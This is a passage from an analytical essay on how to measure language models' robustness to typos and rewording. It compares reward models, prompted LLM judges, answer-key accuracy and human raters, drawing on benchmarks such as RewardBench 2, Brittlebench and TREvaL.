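If Chatbot Arena's users agree about as often as those contractors, Athene-RM-70B is 6 to 17 points below the best possible result. A group of prompted LLM judges had the highest agreement in the experiment, 68.6%, which was not much better than Athene-RM-70B's.

Researchers can raise the limit on agreement by collecting several votes on each pair and comparing the reward model with the majority. This removes the effect of careless votes, but it can't produce a right answer when people want different things. Someone who likes a short reply and someone who likes a thorough one may both be reporting their preferences accurately.

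The limit on how often a reward model can match individual human votes is probably lower for mild perturbations than for ordinary test pairs. One typo in a prompt often leaves the answer about as good as before, and people are most likely to disagree when two answers are close. A reward model that matches individual votes on 60% of such pairs could be excellent, but finding out requires several votes per pair.

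Automatic judges can also agree with each other more often than people do. Gehrmann asked Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5 whether summaries were supported by the articles they summarised. The two models agreed 89% of the time, compared with 73% for the dataset's human raters. But the language models he tested matched the human labels only 70% to 74% of the time. He suggests that the two models rely on similar features of the text, so their agreement is weak evidence that they are right.

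### Human votes and constructed labels

Most benchmarks avoid disagreement by using pairs in which one answer is worse by design. The first *RewardBench* (2024) has such pairs for chat, reasoning and safety prompts. According to Frick and colleagues, some pairs come from existing chatbot tests, with labels checked by hand, while others match correct code with buggy code, or a proper refusal with an improper one. A high score shows that a reward model can detect these faults, but not how often it would agree with people about two ordinary answers.

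*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) is harder than the original RewardBench, and reward models score about 20 points lower on it. It contains 1,865 prompts, about 70% of them unpublished requests from real chatbot users. In most of the benchmark, the reward model has to score one good answer above three bad ones, so random guessing is right 25% of the time instead of 50%.

Some of that fall comes from the format, which requires a reward model to score the good answer above all three bad ones. If it has a 90% chance of getting each comparison right, and its mistakes are independent, it gets all three right about 73% of the time (0.9³). Mistakes on the same prompt tend to occur together, which makes the effect smaller, but a 20-point fall still doesn't mean reward models are 20 points worse than people had thought.

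The labels in RewardBench 2 come from a different source in each of its six domains. These are the results for two recent reward models from the Skywork-V2 series, both with 8 billion parameters:

| Domain | What makes an answer good or bad | Skywork-V2 Llama (%) | Skywork-V2 Qwen3 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factuality | Two language models agree on whether it is accurate | 84.6 | 79.9 |
| Precise instructions | A program checks a rule, such as avoiding the letter "u" | 66.3 | 50.0 |
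| Maths | Majority of generated answers, then a check by hand | 77.6 | 77.0 |
| Safety | Written criteria and human annotation | 96.7 | 94.0 |
| Focus | Bad answers respond to a slightly different prompt | 98.4 | 96.4 |
| Ties | Hand-made questions with several right answers | 81.2 | 72.9 |
| Average | | 84.1 | 78.4 |

Focus is especially relevant to robustness, because a chatbot that misreads a misspelled question also answers a slightly different question. In one example, a user asks for the reasons for and against using the atomic bomb in 1945. The bad answers instead discuss the bomb's effects on post-war relations, its environmental impact and changes in American public opinion. They are fluent and close to the topic, yet the Llama-based Skywork model picked the right answer 98.4% of the time. Older reward models' scores often seemed to depend little on the prompt. A current model that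 is given the clean prompt should have little trouble recognizing a reply that misreads the question, such as one about a Serbian village.

The Ties domain covers the opposite case, in which a model withstands the typo and both of its answers are fine. If a chatbot is asked to name a colour of the rainbow, it can say "red" or "green", and a good judge should score them about equally. The benchmark gives credit when every right answer scores above every wrong one, and when the gap between right and wrong answers is larger than the spread among the right ones. The Qwen3-based model's 72.9% suggests that it often gives equally good answers markedly different scores, which mostly adds noise to a robustness test.

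Preference Proxy Evaluations also has a separate part with constructed labels, which uses 2,555 prompts from tests of knowledge, maths, science, programming and instruction-following. A language model answered each prompt 32 times, and answer keys or programs determined which answers were correct. Athene-RM-70B chose the correct answer over an incorrect one 69% of the time on average. Most of the other reward models did so 60% to 64% of the time.

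Malik and colleagues compare nine tests and treat only two as measuring agreement with a preference rather than correctness. These are RMB, whose preference labels come from a prompted LLM judge, and the voting part of Preference Proxy Evaluations, which is the only one of the nine with labels from human voters.

It isn't clear how well a reward model's benchmark score predicts its agreement with human judges. Malik and colleagues trained 17 reward models and found a correlation of 0.89 between their scores on RewardBench 2 and on the human votes. But these 17 were chosen to cover a wide range of scores, which makes a high correlation easier to get. Among the strong reward models that Frick and colleagues used to train chatbots, higher scores on the first RewardBench were associated with chatbots that people liked less. Skywork's 27-billion-parameter model scores higher on RewardBench 2 than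 its 8-billion-parameter model (75.8% versus 73.1%) but agrees with human voters less often.

### How good are a judge's favourite answers?

In a robustness test, both answers come from the same chatbot, so they usually differ less than answers from different chatbots do. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Establishing Reliability Metrics for Reward Models in Large Language Models*, tested judges on answers from a single model. They took 100 prompts from Anthropic's helpfulness data and had Llama2-7b-Chat answer each one 256 times. GPT-4 rated every answer ten times, and the average rating was used as the answer's quality score.

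Each reward model then ranked the 256 answers. The study's measure, RETA, depends only on the answers at the top of that ranking:

RETA = mean quality of the judge's top quarter / mean quality of all the answers

The score is calculated for each prompt and then averaged. A judge that ranks answers at random gets 1. GPT-4's own ratings give 1.184, the highest possible score.

| Reward model | Accuracy on human-labelled test pairs (%) | RETA | Share of the possible gain (%) |
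|---|---|---|---|
| Starling-7B | 70.6 | 1.063 | 34 |
| Deberta-0.3B | 71.7 | 1.061 | 33 |
| Ziya-7B | 65.7 | 1.039 | 21 |
| RAFT-3B | 83.3 | 1.036 | 20 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 63.2 | 1.032 | 18 |

The last column divides each judge's gain over random ranking by GPT-4's gain. Even the best reward model achieved only about a third of GPT-4's gain. RAFT-3B had by far the highest accuracy on pairs labelled by people, but it was nearly the worst at finding good answers among 256 new ones. Its developers had trained it specifically for the dataset the pairs came from, and Chen and colleagues suspect that some test data leaked into the training.

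These figures measure agreement with GPT-4, not with people. The maximum of 1.184 is too high, because the answers GPT-4 scored highest include some that it overrated by chance. Most of the reward models are old and have 7 billion parameters or fewer, so current ones should do better. The result for RAFT-3B is still a good reason to distrust a single accuracy figure, especially if the reward model's developers trained it on similar pairs.

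### Answers that miss one more requirement each time

The most detailed evidence on small differences comes from a writing benchmark in *From Coarse to Fine* (Ren, Pan and colleagues, 2026). The benchmark takes real writing requests from chat logs and adds five requirements to each, such as a word limit, a numbered list or a mention of three scientists. The language model DeepSeek-R1 answered the full request, then versions with one, two, three and four requirements randomly removed, producing 550 sets of five answers.

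The judge has to rank the five answers by how well they meet the full request. The answer DeepSeek-R1 wrote when shown all five requirements should come first, and the one it wrote when shown only one should come last. This order is based on the number of requirements shown, not on human judgment.

The procedure closely resembles a robustness test in which the judge reads the clean prompt. In both, a model answers a damaged request, and the judge compares the answer with what the user originally wanted. Here the damage is a missing requirement instead of a typo, but a typo can also remove a requirement, for example by making the words "in three paragraphs" unreadable.

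Ren and colleagues define three measures:

- Correlation is Kendall's correlation between the judge's order and the intended one, multiplied by 100.
- The instruction-level score is the percentage of answers that the judge puts in exactly the right position.
- The prompt-level score is the percentage of prompts for which the judge gets the whole order right.

If a judge swaps only the last two answers, nine of the ten pairs are in the right order, so the correlation is 80. Three of the five answers are in the right position, so the instruction-level score is 60% and the prompt-level score for that prompt is zero.

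| Judge | Correlation | Instruction level | Prompt level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-V2 Llama, 8B | 75.4 | 88.7 | 32.9 |
| Writing-Critic-7B | 80.6 | 90.8 | 42.7 |
| Skywork-V2 Qwen3, 8B | 82.5 | 91.7 | 45.3 |
| Qwen2.5-72B, prompted | 93.6 | 96.8 | 78.7 |
| Reward model by Ren and colleagues, 7B | 94.6 | 97.3 | 78.0 |
| People | 95.7 | 97.9 | 79.4 |

The instruction-level figures can't be right as defined. A judge that gets an order wrong must misplace at least two answers, so at most three of the five can be in the right position. The Llama-based Skywork model got the whole order right for 32.9% of prompts, so its instruction-level score can be at most 32.9 + 0.6 × 67.1, or about 73%, but the table gives 88.7%. The printed figures are very close to the percentage of pairs in the right order, which is probably what the program calculated. The other two columns don't have this problem.

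The two general-purpose Skywork models clearly did worse than people, while the specialised 7B model nearly matched them. But the comparison favours the specialised model, because Ren and colleagues trained it on pairs made by the same method of removing requirements. When GPT-4o wrote the answers instead of DeepSeek-R1, the specialised model's correlation fell to 92.5 and the Llama-based Skywork model's rose to 82.8, narrowing the gap from 19 points to 10. With answers from Gemini 2.5 Pro, the figures were 91.2 and 79.5. The specialised model's correlation was still much higher in both cases, so it had learned more than patterns specific to DeepSeek-R1's answers.

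The three annotators also had an advantage because they were told to rank answers by how many requirements they met, not by general impressions of fluency or helpfulness. A general reward model receives no such instruction. If it scores a well-written answer higher even though it is 20 words too long, many users might prefer that answer too.

Correlations with ordinary human ratings are much lower. *AutoMetrics* (Ryan, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) compared automatic metrics with people's 1-to-5 ratings of how helpful chatbot answers were. The best of 19 existing metrics had a Kendall correlation of 0.33, and the best method of any kind reached 0.34. The answers respond to many different prompts, which makes the task harder, and they were not written to have a clear order of quality. The 95.7 for people in the writing benchmark therefore measures how well they count missed requirements, and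 they probably agree less about quality in general.

### Why small differences are hard for general reward models

A general reward model may score an answer slightly lower for missing one of five requirements, but a small difference in style or length can easily outweigh that penalty. The training data often does little to correct this because people choose inconsistently between nearly equal answers. From such pairs, the model learns that the scores should be close, but not which details matter.

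The specialised model was trained on pairs of answers that isolate those details. The rejected answer in each pair was generated from the same request with requirements removed, so training rewards the model for noticing whether an answer meets them. The model is no larger than the Skywork models, which suggests that training data matters more here than size.

Both Skywork models also had their lowest RewardBench 2 scores on precise instructions. This weakness doesn't fully explain their results on the writing benchmark, because the Llama-based model scored higher than the other on precise instructions (66.3% against 50.0%) but lower on writing. A leaderboard can therefore show that a judge has a weakness without showing how much it will matter for a particular kind of answer.

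The writing benchmark gives a rough idea of how well judges detect the smallest differences. Of the ten pairs in each set of five answers, four differ by a single requirement. The Llama-based Skywork model's correlation of 75.4 means that it puts about 12% of all pairs in the wrong order, or 1.2 pairs per set. If all of these mistakes were among the four closest pairs, it would rank about 69% of those correctly. The same calculation gives 93% for the specialised model. Some mistakes were probably on easier pairs, so the true figures are probably higher.

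An accuracy of 69% is close to the 70% in the earlier calculation, where a real 10-point lead for the clean answers shrank to 4 points. A test with 1,000 prompts has a standard error of about 1.6 points, so it would still detect the damage, but a test with 200 prompts would probably miss it. A general reward model can therefore be accurate enough to detect heavy damage but too imprecise to show that a language model withstands light typos.

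### Asking people about clean and perturbed answers

None of these studies reports both human ratings and reward scores for answers to clean and perturbed prompts, which would be the most direct evidence and fairly cheap to collect. Hua and colleagues had people grade answers to reworded prompts, but those questions had known correct answers and no reward model scored the replies.

About 600 different prompts would be enough to test one model on one kind of perturbation, such as typos. The model answers each prompt with and without typos, and three people compare each pair of answers. They have time to look up facts and can call the answers equal. The share of prompts on which the answer to the typo-free version wins would then have a margin of error of about 4 percentage points.

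Before any of this, a separate group of people should read each perturbed prompt and say what they think the user wants. If they can't work out the original question, the researchers should drop the prompt.

The main raters, like the reward model, should see the clean prompt. They shouldn't know which answer came from the perturbed prompt, which model wrote the answers or how the reward model scored them, and the answers should appear in random order. Some replies will reveal that the prompt was perturbed by asking what a misspelled word means. Researchers can't hide this without changing the reply, so they should mark these cases and report them separately. A different group of raters could judge perhaps 200 of the pairs alongside the perturbed prompt. If they rate requests for clarification much higher than the main raters do, the choice of which prompt to show affects human ratings as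 well as reward model scores.

The study also needs control pairs. About 150 should consist of two answers to the clean prompt, to measure the noise floor. Others can follow Ryan and colleagues, who test metrics for sensitivity and stability. Sensitivity is the share of deliberately worsened answers that score lower than the original. Stability is 1 minus the average change in score, on a scale from 0 to 1, when someone rewords an answer without changing its quality. Running both tests on the reward model would help explain its disagreements with people. Including the 150 control pairs, the main part of the study would take about 110 hours of raters' time, at three ratings per pair and three minutes per rating.

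The most important result would be whether the reward model errs equally often in both directions. Researchers should compare its error rate when people preferred the answer to the clean prompt with its error rate when they preferred the answer to the perturbed prompt. With 600 prompts, they could detect a difference of more than about 7 percentage points. A higher error rate in the second group would mean that the reward model makes language models look more fragile than they are.

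If the two error rates are about equal, researchers can correct for them by reversing the earlier formula:

real share = (measured share + a − 1) / (2a − 1)

A measured share of 54% and an accuracy of 70% give 0.24 / 0.40, which is the real share of 60%. But the accuracy has to be measured on the same kind of pair. Using a figure of 90% from an easier benchmark would give 55%, and the typos would seem to do only half as much harm as they really did.

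## Reward scores compared with accuracy metrics and prompted LLM judges

Correcting for a judge's error rate helps only if the judge detects the kind of damage that typos cause. Answer keys, reward models and prompted LLM judges detect different kinds of damage, so they can lead to different conclusions about whether a model is robust, even when each works as intended.

### Three answers about Veronica

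Two of Beaver's answers about Veronica went wrong in different ways. The one to the "that" version lost some detail, and the one to the colon version wrongly linked the name to Virginia. Suppose a program counts an answer as correct if it contains the words "true image":

| Answer | True? | Contains "true image"? | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean question | Yes | Yes | 42.3 |
| "That" version, with less detail | Yes | Yes | 31.9 |
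| Colon version, with the Virginia error | No | Yes | 42.4 |

The program gives all three answers full marks. It misses the lost detail because the shorter answer still contains the right words, and it misses the Virginia error because the answer key doesn't cover the name's origin. A multiple-choice question about the origin would catch that error, but someone has to think to include it.

The reward model lowered the score by a quarter for the missing detail but not at all for the false claim, though the prompts also differed, which may explain part of this. On the scholar riddle, the autobiography lost only 6% of its reward, but a program searching for "Omar Khayyam" would have given it zero.

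### Accuracy with typos, quotation marks and paraphrases

*Brittlebench* (Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) alters the questions of six multiple-choice tests in 15 ways. Some damage the wording by adding typos, dropping small words such as "of", or splitting and merging words. Others put five quotation marks, spaces or line breaks at each end of the prompt, add a persona or an emotional phrase, or use GPT-4o to paraphrase the question.

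Unlike TREvaL, this study checked whether the altered questions were still valid. Three experts labelled samples of the four riskiest alterations, and GPT-5 checked 2,400 altered questions and found only five that had lost something essential. In one kind of failure, splitting the words "greater than" changed the logic of the question. The check covers only whether the correct answer stays the same, so a question can pass and still be quite hard to read. The default setting gives every word a 50% chance of typos.

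The table shows accuracy on the clean questions and the percentage points that models lost under three of the alterations. A negative number is a gain.

| Model | Clean accuracy (%) | Typos | Quotation marks | Free paraphrase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 78.6 | 4.3 | 1.9 | −0.1 |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 74.0 | 9.3 | 0.8 | 4.6 |
| Qwen3-32B | 81.5 | 7.5 | 4.6 | 0.2 |
| Qwen3-8B | 78.5 | 8.5 | 16.5 | 0.4 |
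| Llama 3.3 70B | 66.4 | 7.5 | 6.7 | 0.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 43.5 | 9.3 | 21.6 | −3.2 |

Newer models have since replaced most of these, but the results strongly suggest that typos affect more than just small or old models. GPT-5 lost as much as Llama 3.1 8B, although it might do better with more reasoning. Step-by-step reasoning helped Claude Opus 4.5 only a little, reducing its average loss on three of the word-level alterations from 2.79 points to 2.38.

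Misspelling lowered reward scores much more than synonyms did in TREvaL, and typos likewise lowered accuracy more than paraphrases did for every model in this table. Romanou and colleagues suggest that GPT-4o's paraphrases may even make questions easier by putting them into more standard language.

The damage from successive alterations can also add up. When the researchers applied two alterations in a row to questions from MMLU, a broad test of school and university subjects, some combinations reduced Qwen3-8B's accuracy by about 45%.

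### When the marking goes wrong

Scoring accuracy against an answer key requires a program to find the answer in the model's reply. In this study, the program accepted only a letter inside a marked field. Llama 3.1 8B scored 21.9% with quotation marks around the prompt, and 10.7% when the prompt also included a few worked examples. A model that no longer understood the questions should still score about 25% on most of these tests by guessing, so the most likely explanation is that many replies had no letter in the marked field.

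That is a real failure if another program has to read the reply, but it is much weaker evidence of whether the quotation marks made the answers worse for a person. The study's headline figure, a performance drop of up to about 21%, seems to come from the same combination of model and alteration, so I would give more weight to the typo results.

The opposite mistake can make a model look robust. *LANTERN* (Kodavali and Singh, 2026) tested twelve open models with up to about 14 billion parameters, putting typos in 10%, 30% or 50% of the words in each question. On MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU with ten options per question, Gemma 2 2B scored 7.4% on the clean questions and 22.2% with light typos. Kodavali and Singh count this as resilience, but something probably went wrong with the clean run, since 7.4% is below the 10% expected from guessing and typos don't give a model more knowledge.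 On ordinary MMLU, the same model lost 5 points at the heaviest setting, much like the other models.

Researchers can catch both problems by separately reporting the number of replies with no readable answer and any accuracy below chance.

### Changed rankings and cancelled errors

Romanou and colleagues report that a single alteration changed the order of the six open models in 63% of cases. This is relevant to anyone choosing models from a leaderboard, but the figure counts any change, including two nearly tied models swapping places on one test.

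The rank correlation better shows how much the ranking changed. With six models, swapping two adjacent ones lowers the correlation from 1 to 0.94. Typos lowered it to 0.82 on average, about the same as three such swaps, and some kinds of padding lowered it to between 0.63 and 0.67.

Each of these correlations covers a single test. When I average accuracy over all six tests, typos don't change the order of the six open models. Among all eight models, Claude Opus 4.5 overtakes Qwen3-32B by 0.4 points. Typos therefore seem to change the rankings on single tests far more than the overall ranking.

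Average accuracy can also hide changes that cancel out. Suppose a model answers four questions, with and without typos:

| Question | Clean | With typos |
|---|---|---|
| A | Right | Right |
| B | Wrong | Wrong |
| C | Right | Wrong |
| D | Wrong | Right |

Accuracy is 50% both times, although half of the verdicts changed. Romanou and colleagues measure this with a brittleness score. They count a right answer as 1 and a wrong one as 0, and calculate

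brittleness = mean variance within each question / total variance

Questions A and B have no variance, while C and D have a variance of 0.25 each, so the mean variance per question is 0.125. Dividing this by the total variance of the eight verdicts, 0.25, gives a brittleness of 50%. In the real data, brittleness was about 50% for most of the open models and more than 25% for the commercial ones.

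Brittleness measures inconsistency rather than lost quality, and it also rises when a model guesses. A model that picked a random letter every time would have a brittleness close to 100%, because no question would be consistently easy or hard for it.

On GPQA, a set of very hard science questions, more than half of the variance came from the wording. Romanou and colleagues suggest that many models have already reached a similar level on such tests, leaving robustness as the main difference between them. For the smaller models, guessing seems a more likely explanation. The twelve models in Kodavali and Singh's study scored between 24% and 41% on GPQA, where guessing gives 25%.

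### Does accuracy understate the damage?

Wang and colleagues argue that accuracy does not reveal fragility because a model can still choose the right option when its prompt is altered. This is true of single questions, but if a model scores the right option only slightly above a wrong one, a tiny alteration can also make it choose the wrong one and lose the whole mark. Whether accuracy falls by more or less than the quality of longer answers depends on how many questions are that close.

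One model appears in both TREvaL and Kodavali and Singh's study, which allows a rough comparison. TREvaL's lightest misspelling affects half of the words in the Veronica question, about the same as the heaviest typos in the other study. These are the results for Llama2-chat-13B:

| Measure | Clean | With typos | Drop rate (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean reward (TREvaL questions) | 62.5 | 59.1 | 5.4 |
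| Accuracy on MMLU (%) | 53.1 | 47.0 | 11.4 |

Here accuracy fell by a larger percentage than the reward score. Counting only accuracy above the 25% expected from guessing, the drop was 22%. The questions are different and the reward scale has no natural zero, so this doesn't prove that accuracy is the more sensitive measure. But it doesn't support the idea that accuracy generally makes models look too robust.

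Percentage changes on different scales are a poor guide to how sensitive each measure is. In *Evaluating Whether LLMs Can Reliably Connect the DOTs?*, Hossain, Salvador and Karmaker (2026) had 20 models fill in missing sentences in stories and articles, with instructions that ranged from almost nothing to very detailed. Moving from minimal to moderate instructions raised the average of five automatic similarity metrics from 0.298 to 0.348, or 17%. For the same answers, a prompted LLM judge's average rating rose from 3.70 to 3.80 out of 5, or about 3%.

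A better argument for TREvaL's position comes from Romanou and colleagues, who had Claude Opus 4.5 write out its reasoning. GPT-5 judged that reasoning to be consistently worse on altered questions. Checking only the final letter against an answer key would not reveal this. It would be useful to know how much the reasoning suffered on questions that Claude still got right, because accuracy scores would miss that decline.

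My view is that accuracy misses certain kinds of damage, such as lost detail and muddled explanations, without necessarily understating the total.

### The conflict over fine-tuning

Wang and colleagues concluded that fine-tuning makes models less robust, while Kodavali and Singh concluded that instruction-tuned models are more resilient than base (pretrained) models. What the second study changed explains most of this conflict.

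The paper's evidence comes from IFEval, a set of prompts with instructions that a program can check, such as "use less than 487 words". Kodavali and Singh changed the instructions themselves and updated the checks to match. For example, they replaced a ban on commas with a ban on semicolons, and a request for two different answers with a request for four. Performance fell by 2.85% on average.

These prompts set new tasks rather than perturbing the old ones, because a good answer to the old prompt may be a bad answer to the new one. Some of the new tasks are also harder, since writing four different answers takes more work than writing two. One published example is impossible because it keeps the request for a response "in all lowercase letters" but adds that no lowercase letters are allowed. The 2.85% is therefore weak evidence about the effect of typos or harmless rewording.

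Instruction-tuned models also followed instructions better, which is unsurprising because their developers trained them to do so. The paper supports its claim about resilience partly by noting that these models score higher than their base versions, but a model can score higher without its score dropping less when prompts are altered. The paper gives no IFEval scores for individual models, so readers can't check whether their scores also drop less.

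The same study's typo results are more relevant. Four pairs of base and instruction-tuned models took MMLU with typos in 10% and 50% of the words. The table shows how many percentage points of accuracy each lost:

| Model | Base, 10% | Tuned, 10% | Base, 50% | Tuned, 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 1.6 | 1.0 | 5.0 | 4.6 |
| Gemma 7B | 0.8 | 1.5 | 3.4 | 6.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.8 | 1.8 | 5.8 | 7.1 |
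| Mistral 7B | 1.7 | 1.3 | 6.4 | 5.7 |
| Mean | 1.5 | 1.4 | 5.2 | 6.0 |

With light typos, there is no real difference. With heavy typos, the tuned models lost slightly more on average, but nearly all of that gap comes from Gemma 7B. Without it, the averages are 5.7 and 5.8 points. Repeating the MMLU experiment with different random typos gave standard deviations of roughly 0.5 to 1 point, so most of the differences within pairs could also be due to chance.

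The tuned models did look better on MUSR, a test of reasoning about short stories. With typos in half of the words, they lost 1.1 points on average, while the base models lost 3.0. But one tuned model improved with typos, another's score didn't change, and the tuned Llama model lost more than its base model, so I consider the averages weak evidence of a real difference.

Accuracy thus gives no clear sign that fine-tuning makes models better or worse at handling typos, so the main evidence that it makes them worse is TREvaL's comparison between Alpaca and Beaver.

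The choice of models could explain that result, because Beaver is closely connected to the judge. The choice of measure could also explain it. Fine-tuning teaches a chatbot to write fuller, more helpful answers, which raise its reward but not its score on a multiple-choice test. If typos disrupt that style without affecting the model's knowledge, reward falls while accuracy stays the same, so both studies could be right about what they measured.

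Researchers could test this by giving a base model and its tuned version the same factual questions with light typos and asking for short explanations. A program would check whether each explanation contains the right fact, and a reward model unrelated to either model would score the whole answer. If the tuned model's reward fell more than the base model's but its accuracy did not, style would be the likely cause.

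### Small metrics trained for one job

A judge trained for a single job can sometimes do better than a general one. Gehrmann compared CometKiwi, a translation metric from 2022 with 550 million parameters, with two much larger language models. They had to pick the translation that people had rated higher, using pairs where the human ratings were close. The figures are percentages of correct choices:

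| Judge | German to English | English to German | Chinese to English | English to Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 71 | 61 | 77 | 80 |
| Aya Expanse 32B | 62 | 69 | 76 | 79 |
| CometKiwi | 59 | 68 | 59 | 86 |

CometKiwi beat GPT-4o by 86 to 80 on translations into Chinese and by 68 to 61 on translations into German. It was much worse on translations into English, and its average of 68 was below GPT-4o's 72. All the figures are whole numbers, which suggests about 100 pairs per direction. If so, a lead of six points could easily be due to chance.

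Still, a model with less than a fiftieth of Aya's parameters came impressively close. In robustness tests on translation, a metric that small could score a very large number of altered sentences with little compute. It would need to be given the clean source sentence, for the same reason that a reward model should read the clean prompt.

Gehrmann's experiment on whether articles support their summaries also included a metric trained on SEAHORSE, the collection of human judgments used in the test. This metric had a correlation of 0.59 with the human judgments. The prompted language models, including those that reason at length before answering, had correlations between 0.42 and 0.50.

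The trained metric had an advantage because it learned from the same annotators' habits. Gehrmann also points out that other researchers have found that prompted judges did better in similar comparisons. The experiment included no scalar reward models, so it doesn't show how they would compare with prompted judges or the trained metric.

In a robustness test, if typos might make a model add information that isn't in the article to a summary, a metric trained to detect such additions is worth trying before a general judge. But few open-ended questions have such a metric. For example, nobody has trained one on explanations of what names mean.

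### Prompted judges and reward models

Where no specialised metric exists, the usual choice is between a scalar reward model and a prompted LLM judge.

A reward model normally takes less compute than a prompted judge, which often writes an explanation first and may be a much larger model. If the judge compares two answers, researchers should also run each comparison in both orders, which doubles the compute. Both methods cost far less than human annotators. The two annotators in Hossain and colleagues' study took about eight minutes per sample, and at that pace one person would need over 9,000 hours to annotate TREvaL's 70,000 answers.

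Reward model scores are also easier to reproduce. Anyone who keeps a copy of the weights can rescore the same text years later and get nearly the same score. A prompted judge may choose its words at random, so Hossain and colleagues set the temperature to zero and recorded the exact version of GPT-4.1-mini they used. This helps, but nobody can repeat the experiment exactly if the company that runs the model withdraws it.

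The main advantage of a prompted judge is that researchers can tell it what to look for. They could ask for separate scores for accuracy and detail, which would distinguish the two faulty Veronica answers as a single reward can't. They could also give the judge the right answer, or tell it to accept a polite request for clarification.

Scores for separate qualities may contain less information than they seem to. Hossain and colleagues asked their judge to rate five qualities, including faithfulness to the surrounding text and coherence with it. In the version with detailed instructions, the average scores for these two qualities differed by at most 0.04 points for each of the 20 models. The two qualities may be closely related in this task, or the judge may have based both scores on one overall assessment.

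The freedom to write a judge's instructions also adds a source of error. Hossain and colleagues told their judge that this was "a strict grading task", and a milder phrase might have produced different scores. Gehrmann tried to limit such effects by first tuning the prompt on separate data. A reward model has no grading instructions to reword, but it takes text in a particular template, and its developers' choices about training data affect its scores much as instructions would, though users don't see them.

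### Swapping one judge for another

Hossain and colleagues also tested the effect of changing the judge. GPT-4.1-mini and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite both rated four models' answers to a tenth of the benchmark. Two of the four models had moderately detailed instructions, and the other two had instructions to reason step by step.

| Model | GPT-4.1-mini | Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 4.25 | 4.19 |
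| DeepSeek-Qwen 32B | 4.03 | 3.97 |
| OLMo 2 13B | 4.15 | 4.40 |
| Mistral-Nemo | 4.28 | 4.22 |

GPT-4.1-mini and Gemini both scored Gemma 0.22 points above DeepSeek-Qwen. But GPT-4.1-mini scored Mistral-Nemo 0.13 points above OLMo, while Gemini scored it 0.18 points below. Randomness in the models' writing is unlikely to explain this disagreement, because both judges rated the same answers.

This experiment covered only two pairs of models, and the pair that switched order was close to begin with. On the full benchmark, GPT-4.1-mini rated OLMo and Mistral-Nemo almost equal, at 3.89 and 3.91. It's also unclear which judge was right. Human annotators had checked only GPT-4.1-mini's ratings, which correlated at about 0.6 with each annotator's.

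A judge's bias toward one model's style should distort robustness tests less than leaderboards. Robustness tests compare the same model's scores on original and altered prompts, so the bias cancels in the difference unless typos change the model's style. Researchers can check for this bias by having a second judge score a few hundred pairs, and should do the same with reward models.

### Choosing a measure for the task

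The best measure depends mostly on how much of a good answer someone can specify in advance.

| Task | Main measure | What to check as well |
|---|---|---|
| Multiple choice and short facts | Accuracy | Replies with no readable answer, and verdicts that changed in both directions |
| Maths and programming | Final answers or software tests | Whether the alteration damaged numbers or code |
| Instructions about format or length | A program that tests each instruction | Whether the reply answers the question |
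| Translation, or summaries of a given text | A metric trained for that purpose | Its agreement with people in the language concerned |
| Explanations and advice | A reward model that reads the clean prompt | Facts, in a sample of the answers |
| Open answers where one particular quality matters | A prompted judge with specific instructions | A second judge and a second wording of the instructions |

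An automatic test should come first when one exists, as programming shows. Romanou and colleagues found that when prompts contained split words, models copied the splits into their code, writing "numbe r" for the variable "number", for example. The logic was fine, but the code didn't run, and scores on a standard set of programming problems almost collapsed. A judge that rates an answer's general quality might well overlook a stray space.

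Programs that check whether a reply follows instructions have the opposite weakness, since they can pass an off-topic reply. When someone wanted security tools, Beaver replied about croquet hoops. That reply contains no commas, so it would pass a check for an instruction not to use them.

Many open questions fall between these categories because a good answer should contain a few specific facts but can otherwise vary widely. For these I would score the same answers with both an answer key and a reward model. If a typo in the prompt lowers the reward but the answer still contains the facts, the answer has probably lost detail or changed style, and someone should read a few examples to find out which. If the reward stays about the same but the facts are missing, the model has probably written a fluent but false answer.
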